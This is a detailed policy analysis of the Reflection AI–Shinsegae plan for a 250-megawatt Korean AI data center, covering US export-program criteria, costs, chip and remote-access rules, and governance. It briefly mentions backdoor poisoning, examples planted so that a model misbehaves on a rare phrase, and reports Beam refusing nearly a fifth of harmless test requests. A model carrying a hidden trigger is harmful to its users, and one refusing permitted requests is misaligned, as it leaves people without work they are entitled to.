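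The test applies to the hardware layer as a whole, so a consortium whose servers fell short could make up the difference with American networking equipment, storage or cloud services, which belong to the same layer. On the strictest count, it would need to add about $274,000 of wholly American equipment or services for each hypothetical server. Other items in the layer could lower the American share. Commerce's website, unlike the notice, lists data centers and cooling systems as part of the layer. If Korean contractors did $100,000 of building work for each server and Commerce counted it, the American share would fall to $250,000 out of $500,000 even on the most generous view of the chips. That is 50 percent, one point below the threshold.

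A package that misses the 51 percent hardware threshold can still be designated. The Department of Commerce says it may contact the applicant and ask for adjustments, such as a change of supplier. One passage of the notice lists the hardware test among the requirements that an applicant can avoid only through a case-by-case exception. But a later passage says a package that falls short is "not automatically disqualified", and one that reaches 51 percent is not automatically entitled to designation. Reaching 51 percent is therefore a convenient way for an applicant to satisfy the hardware test, though officials are free to accept less. Any consortium that sells servers with Taiwanese-made processors faces much the same problem in reaching 51 percent, yet Commerce designated 33 packages in its first round.

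### The Korean project against the criteria

No one has published a bill of materials for the Korean site, and much of what the rules cover was still undecided when the companies signed. The table applies the pre-set criteria to the plan as the companies and the press described it.

| Criterion | What the companies have planned or disclosed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1: hardware | Reflection would supply processors that it intends to buy from Nvidia | Met as a plan |
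| 51 percent US content in hardware | No breakdown of cost by origin | Unknown |
| Layer 2: data systems | No named supplier in the reported division of work | Unknown |
| Layer 3: AI models | Open-weight models from Reflection, which released its first in October 2026 | Unmet in March; met since October |
| Ownership of the model developer | Reflection is a New York company with private shareholders | Unknown, probably met |
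| Layer 4: security | No named supplier or published standard | Unknown |
| Layer 5: applications | AI for Shinsegae's stores | Met as a plan |
| American anchor with experience abroad | Reflection is American, but young | Unknown |
| No partners from countries of concern | Neither company is from one; subcontractors not named | Unknown |
| Designation by the commerce secretary | Impossible before April 1 | Unmet in March |

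In the hardware layer, the rule about the largest supplier would probably require Nvidia to join the consortium if Commerce regarded it as the provider of the processors, because processors make up so much of an AI data center's value. But the notice does not discuss resale, and Commerce could instead regard Reflection as the provider because it buys the processors and passes them on. In that case, Reflection's membership might be enough.

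The model layer was the weakest part of the plan in March. Reflection was promising models close to the best in the world but had not yet released an open one. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) dates Reflection's first release to October. A pre-set consortium must be able to deliver a complete package, and a developer without a public model would have had trouble persuading officials that its consortium could.

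Ownership looks like a smaller obstacle. Even if foreign investors had bought every share in Reflection's October 2025 funding round, they would have acquired only about a quarter of the company, so the round alone could not have pushed American ownership below 51 percent. But this calculation does not cover who held the other shares, and Reflection would need to know its investors well to meet the stricter rule on links to countries of concern. If Reflection failed the ownership test, the special rule for open-weight models would not help it much, because another American company would have to take over the deployment and support that Reflection hoped to sell.

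Reflection would also have found it hard to act as anchor. It was a young company, and the Korean project itself would have been a major piece of foreign business. By October the company had agreements with several US government agencies, according to Forlini, but domestic contracts don't demonstrate the international experience that Commerce asks for. A larger American supplier could have led the bid instead.

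Nothing Shinsegae would provide under the memorandum, from land to financing, belongs to the program's five layers. The notice mentions energy only among the optional topics an applicant may discuss. Under the program's rules, Shinsegae therefore looks mostly like a customer that provides a site. It would not need to be a National Champion Enterprise, because it would supply neither the largest share of the hardware nor the models. This could change once the joint venture exists, because cloud services belong to the hardware layer and Shinsegae wants to rent out computing power. If a Korean-controlled joint venture owned the servers and sold access to them, it might become the largest provider in that layer, and the package would then need the exception.

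### Why the on-demand route fits better

Reflection and its partners could have submitted a pre-set application for South Korea alone, since Commerce asks for at least one target country and the exception for national champions is designed for packages aimed at a single country. But they would have had to find suppliers for data systems and security, choose an anchor with a record abroad, and offer the whole package to other Korean buyers. A pre-set consortium looks for customers, whereas Reflection already had Shinsegae as a customer, and the two companies wanted to build one data center.

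An on-demand consortium could leave out layers that the deal did not need. For instance, if Shinsegae planned to prepare its own retail data, the group would not need a labeling company. The law firm Pillsbury says the on-demand route is tailored to specific export opportunities and provides a demand signal from buyers. The memorandum signed by Shinsegae, a large conglomerate, is at least a signal of demand, although it does not commit the company to buy.

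It is unclear who has to find the opportunity. The March release referred to "a specific opportunity identified by the Program", which suggests that officials would find a foreign project and invite American companies to form a team around it. If so, a deal that two companies had already negotiated themselves might not qualify. Commerce's website refers only to an "identified" opportunity and doesn't specify who identifies it. By November the route seemed more open. Stan described it as a way for companies to apply for single deals, and IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) described groups that form around specific overseas deals. The Korean project would fit either description.

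The companies would find it harder to show that the deal serves the national interest. Commerce says in its notice for pre-set groups that a case is generally stronger when demand is proven and American engagement can "materially influence" a buyer choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern. The Korean deal has some demand behind it, but Shinsegae had picked an American partner before anyone could apply to the program. Officials would therefore have little left to influence unless the project stalled and Shinsegae began to look elsewhere. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned against using the program to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway.

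### Applications, designations and the menu

Companies filed 78 applications in the first round, according to the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026), released on July 6. The secretary had not yet made any decisions by then, so the program's first designated package dates from the second half of the year.

The reviews then took longer than planned. Under its targets, Commerce should have answered a complete application filed on the last day, June 30, by about September 19. It designated the first 33 packages on November 16, about two months later. Requests for more information, which the rules allow before an application counts as complete, may have caused some of the delay. The 33 packages are 42 percent of the applications, but that is not a final success rate because rejected groups can apply again.

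Each of the 33 is a consortium, and some companies lead more than one. IANS counted 19 anchor companies on the published list, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake. Stan reported that Salesforce also has a package, which runs on Salesforce's own cloud architecture and uses both its own models and other companies' models. These are large, established businesses with customers in many countries, as the rules for anchors would suggest.

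Neither Reflection nor Shinsegae is among the five leaders named in those two accounts. Shinsegae could not be an anchor because its parent company is South Korean, and a joint venture incorporated in South Korea would be ineligible for the same reason. Shinsegae could be an ordinary member or a local partner, though an application need not list a local partner unless its identity affects the calculation of hardware content. Reflection could be an anchor, a member or a supplier of models to someone else's package. It is unclear from the two accounts whether Reflection has any of these roles, because they do not name 14 of the anchors or most of the other members.

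However, even if Reflection's models were part of one of the 33 pre-set packages, that would matter less to the claim about the March deal than it might seem. Pre-set designation applies to a standing offer, so Commerce would have approved the package for sale in its target markets, but not the 250-megawatt data center with Shinsegae. The companies might later carry out the Korean project through such a package and ask for federal help with it. The project would then be a sale under the program, but hardly the program's first partnership, because 32 other packages received the same status on the same day.

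An on-demand application would connect the program to the Korean site much more directly, because it would have to describe that deal. The companies could file one starting November 30. If Commerce applied the same review targets as in the first round, an application filed that day might not get a decision until mid-February 2027.

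## What the companies agreed and what has happened since

An export needs a seller with something to ship and a buyer who can pay for it, whatever status a government program gives the deal. By early December 2026, almost nine months after the signing, Reflection and Shinsegae had a memorandum, an AI model that anyone can download and a plan for using AI in shops. They do not appear to have announced a data center site, a lender or a chip order.

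### The memorandum's terms

The companies' joint press release, *Reflection and Shinsegae Group to Build Korean Sovereign AI Factory* (Reflection AI, 2026), is the fullest public statement of the terms. The companies plan to build the 250-megawatt site in phases. The release doesn't give a price, location, opening date, number of processors or size for the first phase. The only deadline comes from The Asia Business Daily's *Shinsegae Group to Build Korea's Largest AI Data Center*, which reported that the companies plan to set up a joint venture before the end of 2026.

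Shinsegae is responsible for land, power, permits and financing, so it pays for the data center and handles the work that most often causes delays. Reflection is responsible for chips, models and engineering, which include nearly everything that would earn money for American suppliers.

The companies say twice in the release that the US and South Korean governments support the agreement, but don't explain what that support consists of.

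The Asia Business Daily traced the deal to December 2025, when Chung attended a Christmas dinner hosted by Vice President Vance and then met American business leaders. Laskin visited him in Florida around that time and proposed that they work together. So the deal seems to have started with a pitch from the startup, while the Commerce Department was still collecting comments on how its export program should work. Political contacts may have helped, since Shinsegae also supplied a photograph of Chung with Lutnick at the dinner. If so, the government influenced the deal, but much more informally than it would have through the program.

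### How many processors, and how much money

How much computing a 250-megawatt data center can do depends on how much power each processor needs. Reflection trained its model on Nvidia's GB300 processors, so they are a reasonable basis for an estimate. If each one uses 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the network, and cooling and electrical losses add another 0.5 kilowatts, then 250,000 kilowatts divided by 2.5 gives 100,000 processors.

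The estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. If the 250 megawatts covers only the computing equipment, the site could hold 125,000 chips. If the companies bought a later generation that needed 3.5 kilowatts each, it could hold about 71,000. Even the lowest figure is far more than the 10,500 GB300s that Reflection used in its biggest published training run (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*).

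Press reports put the cost at several billion dollars, but no published budget supports the figure. The forecasting company FutureSearch grouped the Korean project with Reflection's agreements with US agencies and others, and described them as "All memoranda, none priced." As a rough estimate, 100,000 processors would cost $5 billion, assuming $50,000 per processor for complete servers and networking.

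The best comparison for the building is a data center that Samsung SDS, Samsung's information technology company, is constructing in the city of Gumi. Nam (2026) reports in *Samsung SDS breaks ground on AI data center in Gumi* an investment of 427.3 billion won for a site with an initial capacity of 60 megawatts. That is about $318 million at the article's exchange rate, or $5.3 million per megawatt. Nam doesn't say whether the sum includes processors, but it can't include many, because filling 60 megawatts with GB300s would cost about $1.2 billion on the assumptions above. At the Gumi rate, a 250-megawatt building with its power and cooling equipment would cost about $1.3 billion.

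| Part of the project | Estimated cost | Assumed share paid to American companies | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors, servers and networking | $5.0 billion | 90% | $4.5 billion |
| Building, power and cooling | $1.3 billion | 15% | $0.2 billion |
| Total | $6.3 billion | about 75% | $4.7 billion |

These figures leave out electricity, staff and replacement processors. They also depend on the prices assumed. At $70,000 per processor and $12 million per megawatt for the building, the total would be $10 billion, though the American share would still be around two-thirds.

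American companies would pass on much of this money to factories in Taiwan and memory makers in South Korea. If 60 percent of the hardware's price stayed in the United States to cover design, software, some manufacturing and profit, the American share of the whole project would fall to about half, or $3.2 billion. If memory made up 15 percent of the hardware's price and South Korean companies supplied all of it, about $750 million would return to South Korea.

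If the companies built the whole site, it would be a substantial American export, and Nvidia would be the main exporter. The models might bring in very little, because Reflection has released its first one under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use it commercially without paying. The startup would have to earn its income from engineering, support or a share of the joint venture, and the companies have published no terms for any of these.

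Shinsegae would also have to find most of the money for the processors, although Reflection is responsible for supplying them. Reflection has raised about $4.6 billion in total, by FutureSearch's count, which is less than the estimated cost of the hardware. The Asia Business Daily reported that Reflection had already secured a deal with Nvidia for processors, and that this had made the partnership possible. But it gave no quantity or delivery date, so the deal may be only a promise of access to chips once someone can pay for them.

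A first phase would be much smaller. At 60 megawatts, the starting size in Gumi, it would hold about 24,000 processors and cost around $1.5 billion. These figures are probably a better guide to what the companies might order first.

### Progress from April to December 2026

The first visible step after the signing came on April 17, when the two companies announced that they would apply AI to six parts of Shinsegae's retail business: product sourcing, ordering, pricing, logistics, inventory and customer management. Digital Today reported that E-mart would go first. Laskin and his project team were to visit South Korea at the end of the month for workshops with Shinsegae's management. Shinsegae expected the workshops to make the data center's business model more concrete, so the partners were still working out how the country's largest AI data center would make money a month after announcing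 it.

Reflection was also an unusual choice for a retail project, because Shinsegae needs applications and the startup was still focused on building models. In an interview published shortly before the signing, Antonoglou, Reflection's chief technology officer, told the newsletter Turing Post (2026), "The focus right now is just to build the models. Applications will follow".

On the same day in April, Shinsegae suspended talks with OpenAI. Earlier that month, the two companies had announced a memorandum for a ChatGPT-based service that would take E-mart customers from product search through payment to delivery. A Shinsegae official told The Asia Business Daily that the work might overlap with Reflection's and that the group had chosen "selection and focus". Because one American supplier had replaced another, the switch added nothing to American exports of retail AI. The OpenAI memorandum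 lasted only a couple of weeks, which also shows how easily Shinsegae can leave such an agreement.

The joint venture and the site were still unsettled in September, Lee reported. In November, No described the project much as in March, adding that industry officials expected companies across the Shinsegae group to join in. Those companies are the most likely early customers, but sales to them would be weak evidence of demand from the Korean businesses and agencies that the cloud service is meant for. No also reported that Shinsegae's property company had formed a $500 million joint venture with an American developer, OKO Group, in July. The group can evidently complete a large deal with an American partner, although on the estimate above the data center would cost about twelve times as much as that venture.

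The latest news is from December 4, when 김 reported in the business daily Edaily that Shinsegae had bought a stake in an AI company founded by Jeff Bezos. The group was making such investments alongside its data center project, which it had evidently not abandoned. But since September, neither partner seems to have announced a location, a loan, approval for a power connection, an order for chips or a contract with an outside customer. They may have made progress in private, as companies often do before buying land. The next step to watch is the formation of the joint venture, which would presumably borrow the money and sign the contracts. The partners' own deadline for forming it is the end of December.

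Samsung SDS's project in Gumi gives some idea of how long the remaining steps could take. The company had already chosen the city when it signed a memorandum with local authorities in January 2026. Gumi approved the project in late August, construction began in November, and Samsung SDS aims to finish at the end of 2028, about three years after the memorandum. If Reflection and Shinsegae chose a site in early 2027 and moved at the same pace, their first phase would open in early 2030.

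### Reflection's first model

A week before the signing, Turing Post noted that Reflection's page on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, was empty. Reflection unveiled its first open-weight model, Beam, on October 5 and published the weights on October 16.

Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only about 23 billion of them for each token, the fragment of text that a model reads or writes at one step. Its design, called mixture of experts, sends each token to a few specialized parts of the model. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection estimates that running Beam takes a quarter to a third of the computing that many similar models need. Constantin (2026), in *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*, notes that the startup called this figure an approximate comparison, not a measured cost. Reflection also trained Beam to finish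 tasks in fewer tokens. Both savings could let a data center with a fixed supply of electricity serve more customers with the same processors.

In Reflection's own tests, Beam scored 80.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which measures how well a model carries out tasks on a computer's command line. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 88.3. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, Beam scored 80.9 and Inkling, an open model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, scored 77.6.

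Independent results are less flattering. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into a single index. Its November comparison of open-weight models, *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, gave Beam 18 points and Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro 46. Beam came eleventh of the twelve models listed, behind a Qwen model from Alibaba that has about a twentieth as many parameters. Beam's size and American origin don't explain its low score, because another American model, Inkling 2 Small, scored 31 and uses fewer parameters per token. A second FutureSearch forecast recorded that Beam scored 30 and ranked tenth in October on an earlier version of the index. The fall to 18 came after Artificial Analysis rescaled its tests and doesn't mean that the model got worse.

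Beam does better on speed. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, which also covers closed models, ranks it among those that take the least time per task. Though fairly weak, Beam may be good enough for ordering stock or answering customers' questions, but E-mart would need to run its own tests because the index leans toward coding, science and office work. Beam handles only text, so it could not check photographs of shelves. In Reflection's safety tests, it complied with only 81.5 percent of harmless requests. Such tests tend to use requests that look suspicious, so E-mart's customers would probably get fewer refusals than that figure implies.

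The site probably won't run Beam if it doesn't open until around 2030. Reflection is already training a larger model, which The Information expects in early 2027, according to FutureSearch. Beam's scores matter more as evidence of what Reflection can deliver. The startup released an open-weight model within the year, as it had said it would, but Beam is well short of the frontier.

The release also weakens the case for counting Beam as an export under the Korean deal. Any South Korean company can download the weights today and run them on rented machines, whether or not anyone builds the data center.

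### How Reflection pays its bills

Reflection raised $130 million in its first two funding rounds, then $2 billion in October 2025 and a reported $2.5 billion in spring 2026. The last round valued it at $25 billion before the new money, more than three times its valuation the previous autumn. It had around 230 employees by July.

In June, Reflection agreed to rent Nvidia processors at a SpaceX data center for about $150 million a month, up to a total of $6.3 billion through 2029. In July, it signed another deal, worth more than $1 billion, with the cloud company Nebius. The money from the spring round would cover less than 17 months of the SpaceX rent, even if Reflection spent it on nothing else. After the first three months, either side can end the SpaceX contract with 90 days' notice. Reflection could therefore cut its costs quickly, but it would lose much of the computing it needs to train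 better models.

Sales are unlikely to fill the gap soon. FutureSearch's median forecast is that Reflection will be earning $35 million a year at the end of 2027, with a range from $1 million to $350 million. Even the top figure would pay the SpaceX rent for less than three months. The Korean project is therefore important to Reflection despite its uncertain prospects, because a contract to equip and run a large site could quickly and substantially increase the startup's income. The gap also means that Shinsegae depends on a partner that will need to raise more money before the data center opens.

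That money could come from Nvidia, which already holds an $800 million stake. In October, Reuters' *Nvidia in talks to invest further in Reflection AI or buy it* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that Nvidia was in early talks to invest more in Reflection or buy it outright. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake*, described another option, an "acqui-hire" in which Nvidia would take on Reflection's staff and technology without a lengthy review of the deal. No outcome had been reported by November 25.

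The form of any deal would matter greatly to Shinsegae. If Nvidia bought Reflection, it could supply both the chips and the models for the Korean site, and it could easily afford to help finance them. If Reflection's engineers instead left in an acqui-hire, Shinsegae might be left with a memorandum signed by a company that no longer employed them.

### South Korea's largest?

Shinsegae claimed in March that the site would be bigger than any existing or planned AI data center in South Korea. On November 19, No still called it the largest of its kind in the country. Nine days later GS Group, another Korean conglomerate, broke ground on a 1.2-gigawatt AI data center in Donghae, on the east coast. The Donghae site will have almost five times the capacity of the Shinsegae project, and GS plans to double that capacity in a later phase, according to Korea Pro's *South Korea seeks to turn AI data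 center investment into new export* (2026).

| Project | Power capacity | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GS Group, Donghae | 1,200 megawatts, with 2,400 planned in all | Under construction; full operation due in 2029 |
| Reflection AI and Shinsegae | 250 megawatts | Announced; no site named |
| Samsung SDS, Gumi | 60 megawatts, expandable to 120 | Under construction; completion due at the end of 2028 |
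| Hyosung Group, Seoul | 30 megawatts | Open since June 2026 |

The Shinsegae data center is therefore no longer the "largest" even among planned projects, and it has not been built. Hyosung has already opened a data center in Seoul (Lee, 2026, *Hyosung launches hyperscale AI data center in Seoul*), with about an eighth of the capacity that Shinsegae is promising. The Shinsegae site could still be the largest for a time if GS fell behind schedule and the partners built all 250 megawatts quickly. At the pace of the Gumi project, GS would finish first.

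President Lee Jae Myung attended GS's groundbreaking in Donghae, whereas the officials who have publicly celebrated the Shinsegae deal are mostly American. GS cited the region's abundant electricity generation. Shinsegae also needs a site with ample power, because the memorandum requires it to find one that can supply 250 megawatts, and few places can supply that much to a new customer.

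## Who would set the rules for the data center

The plan for the Korean site is detailed enough to test Helberg's forecast that the countries building AI infrastructure now will define how AI is governed. He did not say what he meant by governance, and the result of the test depends largely on that meaning.

Setting the rules ordinarily means making law, but it can also mean controlling supply. A government that can withhold chips can attach conditions to them without any law in the buyer's country. More loosely, setting the rules can mean setting technical standards, the interfaces, tests and certificates that engineers follow because everyone else does. According to CSIS's *Export Nation or Ecosystem Power*, these are among the "architectural control points" that South Korean companies would need to occupy to gain lasting influence.

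At the Korean site, Seoul would hold most of the legal power and Washington most of the power over supply. Standards would come from several places. Nvidia's would probably matter most, because programs written for its processors need extra work before they run on anyone else's. Under the plan as the companies have described it, control would divide roughly like this:

| Part of the site | Who could change it | Who could inspect it | Who could stop it |
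|---|---|---|---|
| Land and electricity | Shinsegae | Korean authorities | Korean authorities and the grid operator |
| Chips | Nvidia, through new hardware and software | The operator | Washington, mainly before delivery |
| Published model weights | Anyone with a copy | Anyone with a copy, but not the training data | Nobody can recall them; Korean law can forbid particular uses |
| Later models | Reflection | Customers, if Reflection publishes the weights | Reflection |
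| Daily operation | Reflection or the joint venture | The operator and Korean regulators | The operator and Korean courts |
| Data and applications | Shinsegae and other customers | Korean regulators | Korean regulators and the customers |

### Chips

The US government's control over the hardware comes from export law. Advanced American processors remain subject to the US Export Administration Regulations after they leave the country, so reselling them or changing their use later can also require a license.

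In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that the chips will end up in China. South Korea is not on the list. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser, though adding South Korea, a treaty ally, would be surprising.

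If the same rules were extended to South Korea, the ownership of the servers would start to matter. In the five countries, chips bound for companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt from the license requirement, provided that someone files the required reports. Reflection could therefore keep importing chips into South Korea without a license, but a joint venture controlled by Shinsegae would need one.

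American chip rules also change often. The Trump administration dropped the Biden-era licensing system four months after its release. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chip sales to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Ten months later, the bureau tightened the rules on Chinese use of chips in other countries. A data center that opens around 2030 will buy its processors under rules that do not exist yet.

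Once the chips are running in South Korea, American officials have less power over them. Export law provides no way to turn off a processor after delivery. Washington could still block replacements, spare parts and software updates, or put the operator on a trade blacklist. That is a serious threat because data center equipment ages within several years.

South Korea could make threats of its own. *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia* (Haggard and McKinney, 2026) points out that Korean firms produce the overwhelming majority of the high-bandwidth memory used to train the most capable models. *The Republic of Korea Is a Key Partner for the United States* (Harold, 2025) also counts control over supply-chain inputs and market access among the country's strengths. But Samsung and SK hynix would lose one of their most important customers if they withheld memory from Nvidia. Seoul is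 therefore unlikely to take that step, though the possibility gives Washington a reason not to start a quarrel.

Korean chips could also replace some of Nvidia's. Rebellions, a chip startup backed by Samsung, SK hynix and the government, focuses on running models cheaply and leaves training to others, according to Gordon (2026), in *Rebellions CEO Sunghyun Park bets Korea’s sovereign AI push will pay off*. Its chips might one day run the models that answer E-mart's customers, but they would not replace the processors needed to train a large model.

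### Chinese-owned customers

When Helberg praised the deal in March, a Korean data center could legally rent American chips to a Chinese company that was not allowed to buy them. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the bureau decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its regulations did not cover selling computing power through the cloud. The rule that took effect on November 19 ended that exclusion for large amounts of computing power.

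The rule applies to data centers anywhere, including South Korea. It covers any customer that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Alibaba's Korean subsidiary would be covered, even though it is a Korean company under Korean law. A Korean startup with a Chinese minority investor normally would not be, but the operator is expected to check direct and indirect ownership. The rule also covers indirect access, such as through a middleman.

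The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's older H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 15,840 units, so a Chinese customer could use about 760 of them before the operator needed a license. The newer GB300 performs roughly 15,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, which gives 60,000 units and lowers the limit to 200 chips.

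At a site with about 100,000 such processors, the license-free allowance for Chinese customers would be about 0.2 percent of the total, or half a megawatt out of 250. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit also applies across "linked data centers" that share work over a network, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading the work over several buildings. It is less clear whether two unrelated Chinese customers would each get an allowance, so a cautious operator would count the two customers' use together.

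A supplier that knew in advance about a large Chinese customer would need a license before shipping the chips. If the customer came later, the site's owner or operator, or whoever else made the transfer, would need the license. A Korean joint venture would then have to ask Washington before signing a big contract with a Chinese company's office in Seoul. Edaily's *美 AI 대중봉쇄 강화...韓 AIDC, 中고객 못 받는다* (2026) reported the news to Korean readers in similar terms, under a headline saying that Korean AI data centers could not take Chinese customers. The headline slightly overstates the restriction, since the bureau will decide applications case by case and smaller customers are unaffected. Commercial recommendation systems are also exempt, so a Chinese shopping site could use the data center to suggest shoes to Koreans, though not to train a large language model.

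Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days to get a license, until about February 17, 2027. The Korean site doesn't exist yet, so it would have to comply from its first day. The bureau has also warned governments that tolerate evasion. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) lists import restrictions and new license rules among the possible penalties. The South Korean government therefore has its own reasons to make sure Korean operators comply.

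The best evidence for Helberg's claim is that American officials changed what a Korean company may sell to a customer in South Korea without any Korean legislation. They acted for reasons in Washington, where the Commerce Department was under pressure just before Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping over reports that it had ignored chip smuggling, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Every American chip that an ally installs extends the reach of such rules, so promoting exports and controlling them support each other. The Bureau of Industry and Security presented both aims together in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

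But this power comes from supplying the chips, so Washington would have it whoever built the data center. If Shinsegae had built the same data center alone, using Nvidia processors to run a Korean model, the same limit on Chinese customers would apply. The rule also covers only who may use the machines. A bank that used them to reject loan applications unfairly, or a shop that misused its customers' records, would not break it. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, not Helberg's department.

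### Weights and updates

American control is weakest over the published model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's Biden-era *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* covered the weights of only certain advanced closed models, and the November rule removed that category. A future administration could create a new category, but it could not retrieve the copies of Beam that people have already downloaded.

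At one byte for each of its 501 billion parameters, Beam takes up about 500 gigabytes, so a Korean ministry could easily keep a copy on a disk in a safe. Engineers with the weights can test the model in Korean without telling Reflection, study its internal activity, train it further on Korean documents and change what it refuses to do. If Reflection went bankrupt, or Nvidia hired away its staff, the model would still run on any suitable machines.

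Reflection AI and Shinsegae promised in their joint announcement that South Korea would have "broad visibility" into the technology, but they did not mention access to the training data. An auditor who has the model's weights can test how it answers the questions she thinks of asking, but she cannot get a list of the documents it learned from. She could not read off from the weights whether Reflection had used Korean newspapers without permission, or whether someone had planted examples that make the model misbehave when a prompt contains a rare phrase. Testing can reveal problems like these, but a clean result doesn't prove that there are none.

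Some scholars see this opacity as an opportunity for countries like South Korea. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), a study of South Korea, Singapore and India, argues that when no one can fully explain a model, authority shifts to the institutions that certify and audit it and require disclosure. Middle powers can run such institutions without leading in computing power. On that view, Seoul would gain more from a demanding certificate for hospital AI that required, among other things, documentation of the training data than from owning the servers. The argument is plausible, but South Korea would need enough skilled testers, and developers would have to want the certificate.

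Updates would depend on Reflection, which alone decides whether to publish its next model and on what terms. Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, warn that open licenses are becoming more restrictive. Under Kimi K3's license, for example, a company that earns more than $20 million a year from selling access to models must negotiate separately with Moonshot before offering Kimi K3. They also note that a laboratory that publishes its models now may later stop.

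Beam's license is permissive, so a Korean operator could keep using the model indefinitely, but by 2030 it would be very old. The operator could try to improve it. The full site might hold about ten times as many processors as Reflection used in its largest published training run, which would be enough hardware. The operator would also need engineers, data and the right to take thousands of processors away from paying customers for weeks. Only the joint-venture agreement can grant that right.

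### Operation, data and applications

It is still unclear who would run the machines. Oladimeji reported that Reflection would be responsible for designing and operating the equipment inside the building. The Asia Business Daily described the memorandum as a plan for joint construction and operation. The difference matters because an operator holds the administrators' passwords, installs software, sees the activity logs and decides whose work comes first.

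US authorities could also obtain customers' data through an American operator. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with a valid order can require a company under American jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. Reflection would be subject to such orders if it controlled customers' data in South Korea. Customers would be better protected if a Korean company ran the site and gave Reflection no access to the data. Encryption helps protect stored files, but the machines usually have to decrypt data to process it.

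Korean law covers what customers do with the site. Besides its privacy law, South Korea has a general AI law, the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence (often called the AI Basic Act), which the National Assembly passed in late 2024 and which came into force in January 2026. It requires safety measures for high-risk uses and openness about how companies use AI. Haggard and McKinney write that it also applies to foreign systems that affect the Korean market, and that major foreign developers must appoint an agent in South Korea to deal with the authorities.

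That reach makes the law's application depend less on where the infrastructure is. If E-mart used an AI assistant to advise Korean shoppers, the act could apply to it whether the servers were in South Korea or in Oregon. A local data center does make the law easier to enforce, because Korean inspectors can enter the building, a court can order the seizure of a server, and the people running the machines live under Korean jurisdiction. To that extent Helberg is right that infrastructure helps a country govern AI, but the country that benefits here is South Korea.

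The act's effect on the site is hard to predict because the Ministry of Science and ICT is still writing the detailed notices and safety guidelines and expects to continue into 2027. Using AI to order instant noodles for a supermarket is unlikely to count as high-impact, but a hospital or government agency that rented computing power from Shinsegae could face much heavier duties.

Korean officials could also stop the project without any AI law by not connecting it to the grid. *Governing AI in the Shadow of Giants* (Draudt-Véjares and Lee, 2026) reports that more than half of the grid expansion projects planned by the Korea Electric Power Corporation, the largest public utility, are behind schedule, mostly because of slow permits. For a data center buying 250 megawatts, permitting delays in South Korea may be a bigger obstacle than US export licensing.

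### Laskin's promise and Helberg's aim

Laskin promised that South Korea could "control, audit and evolve" the infrastructure, while Helberg wanted allies to build with America. Open weights partly serve both aims, because American companies sell the chips and the engineering, and South Korea gets a model that no supplier can take back.

Recent events make that more valuable than it seemed in March. Kan and colleagues report that the US government temporarily banned Fable 5, a closed model from the American company Anthropic, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Astra also faced delays. They expect access to the best American models to become more restricted. In July, *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) reported that fears about access to foreign models had sped up the South Korean government's plan for its own cybersecurity model. A company running Beam on its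 own servers would have kept working through such a ban, but with a weaker model. For cybersecurity, uninterrupted access might not make up for that weakness.

The argument that Korea would remain dependent begins with everything around the model. Nvidia would supply the processors and the software that runs them, and many of the engineers would come from Reflection. In *Exporting Autonomy, Importing Dependency*, the journalism scholar Heesoo Jang traces the term "sovereign AI" through news coverage and argues that governments and companies use the language of autonomy while still relying on infrastructure dominated by the United States. The Korean project fits that description well. Laskin has called open models a Trojan horse for infrastructure, which suggests that the free weights are meant to help sell that infrastructure.

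"Audit" is the most accurate of Laskin's three verbs, although it doesn't extend to the training data. "Evolve" depends on a contract that doesn't exist yet. "Control" applies to the published model but largely not to the chips. Helberg's aim is much easier to meet because it only requires American suppliers, so his statement seldom conflicts with Laskin's. The two would conflict if the joint venture wanted a large Chinese customer, and Washington would then make the decision.

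### South Korea's own policy

South Korea is trying to build its own AI while tying itself more closely to American suppliers, which Draudt-Véjares and Lee call a "dual full-stack" approach. The official plan for 2026 to 2028, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), sets out twelve areas of work, including computing infrastructure, domestic AI models and regulatory reform.

The best-known part is the Indigenous AI Foundation Model Project, a government competition that began in July 2025 and is meant to produce Korean models by 2027. A model must be "domestically designed and pre-trained" and "developed from scratch", so a foreign model with extra Korean training doesn't qualify. Naver, the internet company that had led the Korean debate on sovereign AI, was out of the contest after it used an image-processing component from Alibaba's Qwen.

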